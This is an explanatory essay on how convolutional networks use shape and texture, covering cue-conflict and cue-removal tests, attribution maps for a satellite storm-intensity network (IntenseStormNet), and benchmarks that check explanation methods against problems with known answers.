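Shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same images to a range of convolutional networks and let them answer with any ImageNet category. On average, the networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. The score can also rise while a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights at progressively lower precision, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell but shape bias rose.

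Images made by style transfer may themselves favour texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer spreads texture over the background as well as the object, and also carries over colours and bits of contour from the texture image. An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports the objection about the background. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, though the researchers consider those images harder to interpret.

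The human results have a similar weakness. The icons people clicked on were simplified shapes, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure. Participants asked to choose texture used the same icons, so their answers do not rule this out. Some of the textures were also hard to make out. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed fairly well about the shapes in these images (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly about the textures (0.29).

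Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new score partly reflects the choice of categories, because the researchers picked ten that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture. Still, the score changed so much with the images that it cannot be a fixed property of the network.

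### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in an otherwise normal photograph, rather than making cues conflict, and measure how much of its accuracy the network keeps.

Cutting a photograph into a grid and shuffling the patches disrupts shape but leaves the texture within each patch unchanged. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the outline of a car but leaves many of its parts recognisable, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too.

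The researchers weaken texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, giving more weight to pixels that are closer and more similar in brightness. If we ignore distance and set the brightness tolerance to 4, a neighbour that differs by d gets the weight exp(−d² / 32). In the strip (5, 9, 5), both neighbours differ from the middle pixel by 4, so each gets a weight of 0.61. The middle pixel becomes (9 + 0.61 × 5 + 0.61 × 5) / (1 + 0.61 + 0.61), or about 6.8, which shrinks the bump by more than half. In the strip (5, 45, 45), the dark pixel differs from the middle one by 40 and gets almost no weight, so the edge stays sharp.

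To remove colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people and various networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. This time the people chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
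| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

People and networks both lost the most when the finer shuffle broke up the parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, the form of parts such as a wheel or an ear. Better training also brought ResNet-50 much closer to people without changing its design.

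The comparison between shape and texture is less even than the table suggests, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Some of the larger loss from shuffling must therefore come from the larger alteration. The researchers also mostly chose easy photographs, which a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the finer shuffle. Shuffling did more damage than smoothing in 88% of the categories, so the ranking of shape above texture seems fairly solid for these alterations. But the network does rely on texture, since it lost more than a third of its accuracy when smoothing removed about half the texture.

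### Photographs, medical images and land seen from above

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on five data sets from each of three fields. To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the original accuracy scores 1:

relative accuracy = (altered − chance) / (original − chance).

For example, if a network with ten categories drops from 90% to 50% accuracy, it has kept (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or half, of its advantage over guessing. Most of the results by field are curves plotted against the strength of the alteration, and the table describes these curves in words.

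| Field | Shuffled patches | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Largest loss | Very small loss | Small loss |
| Medical images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Moderate loss for tissue and blood cells, little for skin and retina | Large loss for most data sets |
| Remote sensing | Smaller loss than for photographs | Large loss in all five data sets | Clear loss |

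The medical result makes sense, since stains and skin tones carry diagnostic information. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. In remote sensing, many categories, such as fields and residential areas, have a typical texture but no typical outline. A person sorting these images would presumably use texture too, as forecasters do when they look for bubbling cloud tops, so relying on texture is not always a departure from how people recognise things.

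Part of the difference between fields comes from pretraining. The photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote sensing networks started from random weights. When Burgert and colleagues started the remote sensing networks from ImageNet weights too, the loss from smoothing or greyscale shrank by up to 20%, though the broad pattern remained. Because the remote sensing images were colour pictures of the ground, the results make it plausible that a network trained on clouds would rely on texture, but confirming this would require a test on clouds.

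### How one network can pass one test and fail the other

Testing a classifier on images with contradictory cues shows which cue has more influence on its predictions, while removing a cue shows how much its accuracy depends on that cue when the others are still present.

Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, and picks the category with the most points. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", and it follows texture in every other such conflict, so its shape bias is 0. If we erase the texture from a normal photograph of an elephant, "elephant" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so the network loses no accuracy.

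The reverse can happen too. Suppose shape is now worth 3 points and texture 2, but half the photographs are close-ups with no visible outline. The network follows shape whenever the two cues conflict, but if texture is erased, it can only guess on the close-ups.

Real networks show similar mismatches. Training on repainted images greatly raises shape bias, but according to *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained this way loses about as much accuracy as an ordinary one when image patches are shuffled. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images generated from the same 16 patches, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Only the arrangement differs, so a network has to use it to classify both images correctly. Training on repainted images had little or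 no effect on this ability. A high shape bias may therefore mean only that a network makes less use of texture.

Coldness, brightness and bubbling usually occur together in cloud tops, so a storm network could give bubbling the most weight and still find most storms after smoothing removes it. A small drop in accuracy would show that the network can manage without bubbling on typical storms, but not that it ignores bubbling. To find out which cue has the most influence on the network, researchers would also need tiles in which the cues conflict, such as bubbling cloud that is relatively warm or smooth cloud that is very cold.

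### The same test on storm clouds

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have smoothed satellite images of storms and measured how much detection fell. The closest ones removed other information. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) reports that removing all geostationary satellite images lowered a rainfall model's critical success index for current rain by 0.03 to 0.05. Mitchell and colleagues separated average brightness from texture, but in a model with hand-designed inputs. Researchers have also removed spatial information from GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar data, but this takes away much more than texture.

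*Multi-Resolution Analysis of the Convective Structure of Tropical Cyclones* (2025) comes closer to this kind of test. It compares a convolutional network trained on satellite images of tropical cyclones simplified with wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine patterns, with a similar network trained on the original images. Both networks had to recognise 24-hour sequences that lead to rapid strengthening. The network trained on simplified images caught 80.77% of these sequences, and 84.62% when it also had data about the storm's surroundings. Those percentages match 21 and 22 cases out of 26, so the difference may be a single case. Like Lee and colleagues' retraining, the comparison does not show what the network trained on the original images relied on.

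A direct test would use the bubbling-cloud network without retraining it. Researchers could mark the high cloud in each tile by temperature, for example everything colder than 250 K, and apply a bilateral filter to the visible images only within that area. The filter should average only pixels inside the marked area, so that the cloud keeps its outline and no dark ground is mixed in. Adding a constant to each cloud would then restore its original mean brightness. All five visible images in a sequence need the same treatment, because otherwise the network could detect the lumps in an unfiltered one. The infrared images would stay unchanged. Averaging the visible images in square blocks would be simpler, but it would add a grid of edges across the cloud.

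Before running the network, the researchers should check that smoothing has lowered the contrast statistic without changing the mean brightness. They could then compare the probability of detection on the original and smoothed images, using the same radar labels and threshold. Testing several strengths of smoothing would show whether detection falls steadily as the lumps fade. They should also compare the false alarm ratio, because a network could keep the same probability of detection just by flagging more of everything.

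A bilateral filter largely preserves strong shadows and the sharp rims of overshooting tops, whereas an ordinary blur would weaken them. Comparing the two could help show which cues Lee and colleagues' network used, since it may have relied on shadows rather than lumps. If both filters removed the same amount of fine texture but only the blur hurt detection, the network would be more likely to rely on shadows and rims than on fine texture.

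The opposite test would be to shuffle patches of the visible images. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels are 8 km wide, large enough to contain several small lumps but too small to preserve the outline of a storm. The infrared images and radar labels would have to be shuffled the same way. A network that relies on bubbling should still perform fairly well, apart from errors where patches meet.

### When the altered image is itself the problem

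Detection could also fall because the network has never seen anything like the altered images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), researchers blacked out 75 small squares in each photograph, a little over a third of the image. A ResNet-50 then tended to give answers such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle", which were unrelated to what was still visible. The black squares removed information, but they also added a pattern that affected the network's answers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about filling gaps with any fixed value, including the average.

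Burgert and colleagues tested how much the seams between shuffled patches lower a network's score by copying them onto the original, unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.54 on photographs with seams alone and 0.07 on shuffled ones. Shuffling lowered the score further, but the seams accounted for a large part of the loss. The newer ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the seams alone, so the size of the problem depends on the network, and a control from one network may not hold for another.

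Smoothed clouds need their own control, and one option is to change the image by the same amount without removing the lumps. For example, smoothing the strip (5, 9, 5) to its average of about 6.3 changes the pixels by +1.3, −2.7 and +1.3. Applying those changes in a different order gives about (2.3, 10.3, 6.3). This strip has the same mean as the smoothed one and is just as far from the original, but it still has a bump. On a full image, this control would add grain to the cloud and leave the original lumps underneath.

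In a hypothetical example, the network detects 70% of the convection in the original images, 35% after smoothing and 62% in the grainy control. Smoothing lowers detection by 35 percentage points and the control lowers it by 8, so unfamiliarity alone would be a poor explanation for the drop after smoothing. If detection also fell to 35% in the control, the experiment would provide little evidence about the role of bubbling.

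*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. It replaced activity inside an image network with average values and compared the damage with that from a meaningless change of equal size. On ordinary photographs, the effect specific to the removed content was typically a quarter as large as the effect of the meaningless change. The paper also warns that averages taken from unsuitable data disturb the network in both conditions and hide the difference between them. This is another reason to keep each cloud's mean brightness instead of using an average from the whole archive.

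The grainy control is imperfect because smooth stratiform cloud was common in the network's training data and grainy cloud was not, so the control may disturb the network more than smoothing does. A second control could exaggerate the lumps by reversing the changes that smoothing makes. If the network relies on bubbling, detection should stay steady or rise with exaggerated lumps and fall with smoothed ones. If editing itself impairs detection, it should fall in both cases.

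Retraining on altered images would make them familiar to the network, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that this is expensive and requires a model that the researchers can modify. It could also defeat the purpose, since a network trained on many smoothed storms will learn to find storms without texture.

The previous section's check on real storms needs no image editing, because it tests whether the network detects lumpier storms more often than smoother ones of the same brightness and temperature. Matching the storms by time of day and radar echoes as well would make the comparison fairer, but the lumpier storms might still be younger or differ in some other way that affects the network. Smoothing avoids that problem because it compares each storm with a smoothed copy of itself, so if both methods gave the same answer, there would be strong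 evidence that the network uses bubbling.

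## Severe thunderstorms learned from experts' labels

Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues trained the network in *A Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection of Intense Midlatitude Convection* on labels from people, whereas the bubbling-cloud network got its labels from radar. Three of the co-authors labelled every storm image as intense or ordinary, and the network learned to predict their choices. Attribution maps suggested that it relied mostly on features the experts had looked for. The maps also highlighted one that the experts had not consciously used, a sharp change in temperature at the edge of the cloud.

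### Patches, labels and inputs

The data come from 29 stormy days between May and July 2018. Cintineo and colleagues located storms with a radar-based tracking system and kept those that lasted at least 45 minutes and at some point produced two or more lightning flashes a minute. At five-minute intervals they cut out a patch of about 64 by 64 km centred on each storm, which gave 222,854 patches from 14,745 storms.

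Each patch consists of three GOES-16 images taken at about the same time: a visible image of 128 by 128 pixels, an infrared image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a lightning map of 32 by 32 pixels that shows how many flashes touched each pixel. The network gets no image sequence, so it cannot measure motion.

The experts labelled a patch "intense" if they saw accepted signs of a strong storm, such as an overshooting top, a cold-U, an above-anvil plume, strong texture or cloud spreading out at the top. They could also see radar contours drawn over the images, and where the satellite signs were unclear, they looked for echoes of 50 dBZ or more. Some labels therefore contain radar information that the network never received. The experts labelled about 10% of the patches "intense".

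The visible and infrared images pass through one stack of convolutional and pooling layers, and the lightning map passes through another. Dense layers then combine the results with four numbers (latitude, longitude, the satellite's viewing angle and the sun's angle) and output a probability that the storm is intense. In an earlier design, all three inputs shared a stack, and the network did worse than one with no lightning data. With separate stacks, adding lightning data raised the best critical success index by 0.035.

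Cintineo and colleagues trained the network on 18 of the days, used eight for validation and three for testing. On the validation days, the critical success index peaked at 0.59. At the probability threshold that gave this score, the network flagged almost exactly as many patches as the experts, so it caught about 75% of the intense patches and about 26% of its flags were wrong. On the test days its probabilities were much too low, and the researchers do not know why.

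### Saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation

The researchers used two kinds of attribution map. A single linear unit can illustrate the difference. If its inputs are 2 and 1 and its weights are 3 and 1, its output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. For example, suppose a model adds two inputs with weights of 3 and 1, so that inputs of 2 and 1 give an output of 7. Raising the first input to 2.1 raises the output to 7.3, while raising the second to 1.1 instead raises it to 7.1. The gradients are therefore 3 and 1, the same as the weights. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the image. The computer works backwards from the output, using the chain rule to combine the effects of successive layers, and obtains the gradient for every pixel in one pass.

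Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the inputs. The first input contributed 3 × 2 = 6 and the second 1 × 1 = 1, for a total of 7. In a deep network, the method starts from the prediction and works back one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the prediction to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If our unit's share were 14 instead of 7, it would pass back 12 and 2. Every pixel ends up with a score, called its relevance.

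If the first input were 0, its gradient would still be 3, because raising it would raise the output, but its contribution would be 0. A saliency map therefore shows which pixels would alter the prediction if they changed, while a relevance map shows which pixels contributed to the prediction the network made.

Cintineo and colleagues used a version of relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. Suppose our unit has a third input of 1 with a weight of −2, so that the contributions are 6, 1 and −2 and the output falls to 5. This version ignores the −2 and divides the 5 between the first two inputs in the ratio 6 to 1, giving them about 4.3 and 0.7. The researchers chose it because it produced more coherent maps than the alternatives, but its maps leave out any evidence against an intense storm.

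A simpler way to estimate each input's contribution is to multiply the input by its gradient. For the original linear unit, this also gives 6 and 1. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (2026) compares a map made this way with a map of the gradients alone, for a network that forecasts radar images. Both maps were strongest in the storm's core, but the core stood out more in the multiplied version. Some of that extra contrast is automatic, because areas with almost no echo have inputs near zero and so get low scores however sensitive the network is to them.

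### What the maps highlighted

The published maps cover ten hits, five false alarms and five misses. The network gave each hit a probability above 99%. The table gives the number of hits in which the researchers saw high relevance on a particular feature of the infrared image.

| Feature of the infrared image | Hits, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Overshooting top | 7 |
| Sharp temperature gradient at the cloud edge | 4 |
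| Warm, clear air around the anvil | 4 |
| Part of a cold-U or a similar pair of warm and cold areas | 2 |

In the visible images, relevance was high where the cloud had a bubbling texture, both in overshooting tops and elsewhere. The saliency maps also showed that more texture in and around the overshooting tops would have raised the probability. In the lightning maps, relevance was markedly higher where there were at least ten flashes in five minutes.

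The false alarms, all with probabilities above 87%, had high relevance on the same kinds of feature as the hits. Their overshooting tops looked weaker and their clouds less textured, and the researchers suspect that the network gave too much weight to lightning. A relevance map can therefore highlight sensible features even when the prediction is wrong.

The relevance maps for the misses were almost blank. The network had given these storms probabilities below 1%, so the method had very little to divide among the pixels, and it also discards negative contributions. Saliency was more informative, showing that larger and colder cloud tops would have raised the probability. This makes sense because the missed storms seemed to be at an earlier stage of growth.

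Twenty patches are fewer than one in 10,000, and the network was almost certain about the ten hits. The researchers also identified the highlighted features by eye. A stronger analysis would mark the overshooting tops in a few thousand randomly chosen patches and compare how much of the relevance falls on them with how much falls on equally cold cloud nearby. Even then, the maps would be good evidence only if the method is accurate, and researchers can check that directly only on problems with a known answer.

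The above-anvil plume was on the experts' list, but the maps showed no explicit response to it. The developers, most of whom worked at CIMSS, a satellite research institute in Wisconsin, had expected one. An early CIMSS blog post, *The probability of "intense convection" using geostationary satellite data*, lists plumes among the features the model had learned. It also lists the spreading of the cloud top, a motion that a network given single images could recognise only indirectly.

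The network still gave high probabilities to many storms with plumes. Cintineo and colleagues point out that the network responds to the intense overshooting top that produces the plume and to the cold-U that often accompanies it. If those features are enough for the prediction, learning to recognise the plume as well would hardly lower the loss. Detecting the plumes themselves probably requires a network trained for that purpose, as in *Automated Detection of the Above-Anvil Cirrus Plume Severe Storm Signature*.

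### Shuffling one input at a time

Cintineo and colleagues also ran two permutation tests on 36,900 daytime patches from the validation days. In the single test, they shuffled one input at a time, so that each storm got, for example, another storm's infrared image, and restored it before shuffling the next. In the successive test, they left the most important input shuffled while they retested the others, then left the two most important shuffled, and so on.

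Shuffling the infrared images had by far the largest effect, lowering the area under the ROC curve from 0.986 to 0.700. Visible images ranked second and lightning third in the single test, but their order was reversed in the successive test. Location and angles came last in both tests, which is reassuring because a network could have relied on location by learning which regions had the most intense storms in 2018.

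The researchers attribute the reversal to the strong correlation between the visible and infrared images. Correlated inputs can change a ranking, but usually in the opposite direction. McGovern and colleagues recommend the successive test because it can reveal the importance of an input that another input duplicates.

Two invented networks show what can happen. In the first case, half the clouds are storms, all cold and bumpy, and the rest are warm and smooth. The network gives one point for cold and one for bumpy. In the second, cold-bumpy, cold-smooth, warm-bumpy and warm-smooth clouds are equally common, and only the cold-bumpy ones are storms. The network gives a point only to clouds that are both cold and bumpy. Both networks start with a perfect score of 1 for area under the curve.

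| Invented network | Loss from shuffling texture alone | Further loss from shuffling texture after temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Adds two cues that always agree | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Requires both cues at once | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Once temperature is unreliable, texture should matter more if the two cues duplicate each other, but less if the network needs both, because bumps mean little without the right temperature. In the real test, the visible images dropped a place in the ranking after the infrared images were shuffled, which suggests that the network needs both. A network that had learned to count bumps only on cold cloud would behave this way, and doing so would be sensible because low cumulus can also be lumpy. The ranking alone cannot confirm this, since the visible images may have dropped because lightning became more useful.

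The tests also cannot isolate a single feature. Shuffling an infrared image removes the overshooting top, the cold-U, the cloud edge and the overall coldness all at once. The network might have lost most of its skill because its input no longer showed how cold the cloud was.

The visible images are blank after dark, so comparing night with day is another way to test how much the network needs them. Its critical success index was higher at night, so it can do well without visible texture. But the night-time storms were different storms, and the researchers suggest that more of them were mature and easy to recognise. The experts could not see texture at night either, so their labels for those patches must have depended on the infrared images and the radar contours.

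### Labels from people who look for the same signs

The experts looked for overshooting tops, cold-Us and texture, and the maps highlighted all three, though only parts of the cold-Us. This agreement is partly circular because the network learned from the experts' labels. If the three experts had believed that round clouds were intense, a good network would have learned to recognise roundness, and its maps would have agreed with the experts just as well.

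The labels did not mark the features, so the network still had to find them itself. It could have relied entirely on coldness or lightning, and the plume shows that a sign on the experts' list need not appear in the maps. The maps are therefore reasonable evidence that the network learned to recognise storms roughly as its labellers did, though they are little evidence of whether the labellers were right.

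Severe weather reports can help with that, because Cintineo and colleagues did not use them as labels. The researchers linked storms to official reports of tornadoes, hail at least an inch (2.5 cm) across and gusts of at least 50 knots. Of the intense patches, 55.5% came from storms with such a report, compared with 5.6% of the ordinary ones. The signs the experts looked for evidently distinguish dangerous storms from the rest.

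But the reports mainly support the experts' judgement. Any network that reproduced the labels well would show the same link with severe weather, whether it recognised overshooting tops or only very cold cloud. The labels also leave out many patches from severe storms. About 11,200 of these patches were labelled ordinary (5.6% of all ordinary patches), nearly as many as the 12,500 labelled intense. Many of them probably show a storm before it became strong or after it had weakened, because a single report at any time made every patch of that storm count as severe.

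The researchers also compared the network's output directly with the reports. On the three test days, 318 storms produced severe weather. The network's probability reached 50% before the first report for 153 of them, with a median lead time of 24 minutes. That would be useful to a forecaster, but the network gave no such warning for the other 165.

The most informative patches would be those on which the network and the experts disagreed. If patches labelled ordinary came from severe storms much more often when the network gave them high probabilities than when it gave them low ones, the network would have found something in the images that the labels did not capture. Cintineo and colleagues had the data for this comparison but do not report it.

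Another option would be to train a network on the severe weather reports and see whether the same features appeared in its maps. But reports are imperfect labels because somebody has to be there to observe the hail or wind. In September 2019, a storm in Arizona reached a probability of at least 90% and had a clear overshooting top and plume. The US National Weather Service issued a warning, but nobody reported severe weather. Labels based on reports would have marked that storm as harmless.

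### Sharp temperature changes at the cloud edge

The circularity objection applies less to the cloud-edge gradient, because the experts did not consciously consider it when they chose the labels. In four of the ten hits, relevance was high where the infrared image changed abruptly from cold cloud to warm surroundings. In three, according to the saliency map, a sharper change would have raised the probability further.

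Cintineo and colleagues offer a physical explanation. A strong updraft produces a very cold overshooting top, and strong winds high in the atmosphere keep the anvil from spreading far upwind, so the coldest cloud lies close to the upwind edge. If the cloud top is 90 degrees colder than the ground, the average gradient is 6 degrees per km when the edge is 15 km away, but only 1.5 degrees per km when it is 60 km away. Strong winds aloft often come with strong wind shear, a change of wind with height, which helps some storms organise and become severe.

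The researchers also argue that the gradient is unlikely to be an accident, because the network correctly identified other features known to matter. This argument is weak because a network can use a sound feature and a spurious one at the same time, and training reinforces both if they help predict the labels. Temperature gradients also had high relevance in the false alarms.

A method that forecasters used decades earlier provides better support. NOAA's *A Scheme for Estimating Convective Rainfall from Satellite Imagery* (1977), by Roderick Scofield and Vincent Oliver, lists five clues for finding the active part of a storm, and the first is a tight infrared gradient at the edge of the anvil. Scofield and Oliver explain that the anvil stretches downwind, leaving the coldest cloud near the upwind edge, and that storms in little wind shear have a fairly even gradient all the way round. They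 were estimating rainfall, so they did not claim that a sharper edge meant more hail or wind. Cintineo and colleagues may well be right that the link with severity was new, but experts already knew that the edge showed where the updraft was.

Storm spotters on the ground use a similar sign. The US National Weather Service tells its volunteer spotters that a thick anvil with smooth edges suggests a strong updraft and a thin, fuzzy one a weaker updraft. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Storm Spotters' Guide* likewise lists a crisp edge as a sign of strength and a diffuse edge as a sign of weakness. But an edge that looks crisp to the eye does not necessarily produce a steep gradient across infrared pixels 2 km wide, so the crisp edge and the steep gradient may be separate effects of a strong updraft.

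The highlighted edges may also have less interesting explanations. The experts may have been influenced by sharp edges without noticing, in which case the network learned another of their habits. The edge could also indicate the storm's size. Each patch extends only about 32 km from its centre, so a very large anvil can fill it, while a smaller or more isolated storm leaves an edge and some clear air in view. The researchers suggest that the clear areas highlighted in some visible images may reflect how isolated the storm was.

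The maps of other networks also highlight cloud edges. *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* reports high relevance at cloud boundaries for GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar echoes. *Physically Explainable Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Using GOES-16 Satellite Observations* (2023) describes a network that predicts where new storms will form. In one of its cases, temperature gradients at cloud boundaries contributed to a correct prediction. However, when a storm is just forming, an edge may show only that there is a cloud. These results make it more likely that networks use cloud edges, but not that sharp edges indicate severity.

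To find out whether this network uses the gradient, researchers could edit the infrared image and run the trained network again. They could warm the outer few kilometres of the anvil so that the temperature changes gradually, while leaving the overshooting top and the clear air unchanged. As a control, they could make an equally large change to the middle of the anvil, away from the overshooting top. If softening the edge lowered the probability much more than the control did, the network would very probably be using the gradient.

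Researchers could use the archive to test whether the gradient indicates severity, without using the network. They could compare storms with equally cold tops and equally large anvils and check whether those with sharper upwind edges produced more severe weather. They could also compare the edges with wind measurements. If the physical explanation is right, the sharpest upwind edges should occur in strong shear, and much of their link with severe weather should disappear among storms with the same shear and updraft strength.

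### The model since 2020

The developers now call the model IntenseStormNet. Cintineo and Lindstrom (2024) report in *Using AI to predict convective hazards* that it runs in near real time, day and night, without radar. They also show it identifying storms in Argentina that brought hail, wind damage and flooding, which is encouraging because the network was trained only on storms in the United States.

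The developers also report that the model underestimates storms with little or no lightning. This may be partly because every storm in the training set had to produce at least two flashes a minute at some point. Alaska is outside the lightning sensor's view, so for a storm there in 2019 the developers trained a version without lightning data. That version's probability for the storm peaked at only 36%, though it stayed below 5% for all the neighbouring storms.

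IntenseStormNet's output is also an input to ProbSevere v3, a set of decision-tree models that combine radar, satellite, lightning and forecast data to predict hail, wind and tornadoes in the next hour. *ProbSevere version 3* (2024) reports that the developers trained and tested these models on data from 2018 to 2023. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, put them into operation in August 2025, according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*.

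The use of IntenseStormNet in ProbSevere v3 gives some further evidence about the circular labels. ProbSevere v3 predicts severe weather rather than experts' opinions of clouds, so IntenseStormNet's output would add little to it if that output reflected only the experts' habits. CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3* reports that IntenseStormNet is the more important of two satellite inputs once a storm is mature, while the cloud's growth rate matters more for younger storms. In one young storm in Illinois, setting the growth rate to zero lowered the predicted probability of severe weather from 30% to 14%.

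In CIMSS's *Satellite-based AI products in Northern Plains convection*, IntenseStormNet's developers still list pronounced gradients at the anvil edge among the features that raise the network's probabilities, but they give no new test. In 2020 they left further analysis of the gradient and its physical cause to future work, and no study up to 2026 seems to have softened a storm's edge and measured the change in the network's output.

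## Explanation maps tested on problems with a known answer

The storm maps in the previous section looked reasonable because they highlighted overshooting tops and bubbling texture. The network may rely on those features, or the method may tend to highlight them regardless of what the network uses. For example, a method that marked bright lumps and sharp edges would highlight overshooting tops even if the network used only the average temperature.

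Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "cat". A map that highlights the ears and nose does not prove that the network used them, even if it makes sense to people. Deleting the highlighted pixels can show that one method finds pixels that matter more to the network than another method does, but even the best method may be far from right. To measure a method's error, researchers need a problem in which they know each pixel's contribution beforehand.

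### A made-up climate problem

Mamalakis and colleagues built such a problem from a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the normal value for the season. Each map has 458 cells of 10 by 10 degrees. The correlations between cells come from real monthly observations, so neighbouring cells tend to be warm or cold together.

The researchers then calculated a target for each map, standing for the climate of some region, by adding up one known function per cell:

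y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each function consists of six straight segments with random slopes and passes through zero, so a cell at its normal temperature contributes nothing. If a cell's function has a slope of 2 for warm anomalies and 0.5 for cold ones, an anomaly of +1 contributes 2 and an anomaly of −1 contributes −0.5. Real climate can be asymmetric in this way, since El Niño and La Niña do not have exactly opposite effects outside the tropics. Because y is the sum of the cells' contributions, each contribution is known exactly, however irregular the functions are.

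The network was fully connected, so it had no filters. After training on 900,000 maps, it explained just over 99% of the variation in y on the other 100,000, while a linear regression explained 65%. The network has to be this accurate because the known contributions come from the formula and apply to the network only if it has learned the formula.

Most of the methods that did well are closely related to input times gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. Integrated gradients changes a baseline image into the real one in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in each pixel. Occlusion sets one cell to zero and measures how much the output changes. These three methods all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true maps, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So did the z-rule, a version of relevance propagation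 that keeps both positive and negative contributions.

The plain gradient had an average correlation of almost zero because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, not because it is faulty. If a cell's function is a straight line with a slope of 2 and its anomaly is −1, the gradient is +2 and the contribution is −2. About half of all anomalies are negative, so the gradient and contribution maps disagree on the sign about half the time.

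More worryingly, the positive-only rule, which Cintineo and colleagues used for their relevance maps, showed the whole Atlantic as raising the target in one test map, when the ocean had lowered it. A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. The first unit adds the inputs a and b, the second copies b, and the output is the first unit minus twice the second. If a is 3 and b is 1, the units are 4 and 1 and the output is 4 − 2 = 2. In fact, a contributes 3 and b contributes 1 − 2 = −1. The positive-only rule ignores the second unit, gives the whole output of 2 to the first, and divides it between a and b in the ratio 3 to 1. So b receives +0.5, although it lowered the output.

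A feature highlighted in the storm maps could therefore have counted as evidence against an intense storm. This is somewhat less of a concern for texture and sharp cloud edges, because the saliency maps agreed on those features.

Even the 0.8 is hard to interpret, because the cells are correlated. If two cells always have the same anomaly and y is their sum, a network can predict y perfectly by giving one cell double weight and the other none. An accurate map of that network would not match the formula. The cells in the benchmark were less strongly correlated than this, but some of the shortfall from 1 may still come from the network rather than the maps.

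### Circles and squares

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) created a second problem, this one for convolutional networks. Each 65-by-65-pixel image contains circles and squares, and the network has to decide which shape covers more pixels. Every pixel in a square counts towards the answer "squares", and every pixel in a circle counts against it. The network had three convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and then three dense layers. Trained on 450,000 images, it classified slightly over 99% of the test images correctly.

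The table compares the methods' correlations with the truth in the two benchmarks. The climate figures are averages, except for the positive-only rule, and the shape figures come from individual example images.

| Method | Climate, fully connected network | Shapes, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients, z-rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
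| Positive-only rule | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| Composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

Deep SHAP estimates how much, on average, adding an input to different combinations of the other inputs changes the output. The composite rule uses the z-rule in the dense layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. It did best even though one of these two rules did worst when used alone. Mamalakis and colleagues explain that the z-rule gets the signs right, while the positive-only rule keeps the map smooth. Smoothness matters because gradients in deep networks can vary almost at random from one pixel to the next, a problem called gradient shattering.

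The benchmark may favour smooth maps, though. The true map has the same value everywhere inside a shape, but a network could estimate a shape's area from its outline. An accurate map of such a network would highlight only the outlines and score badly.

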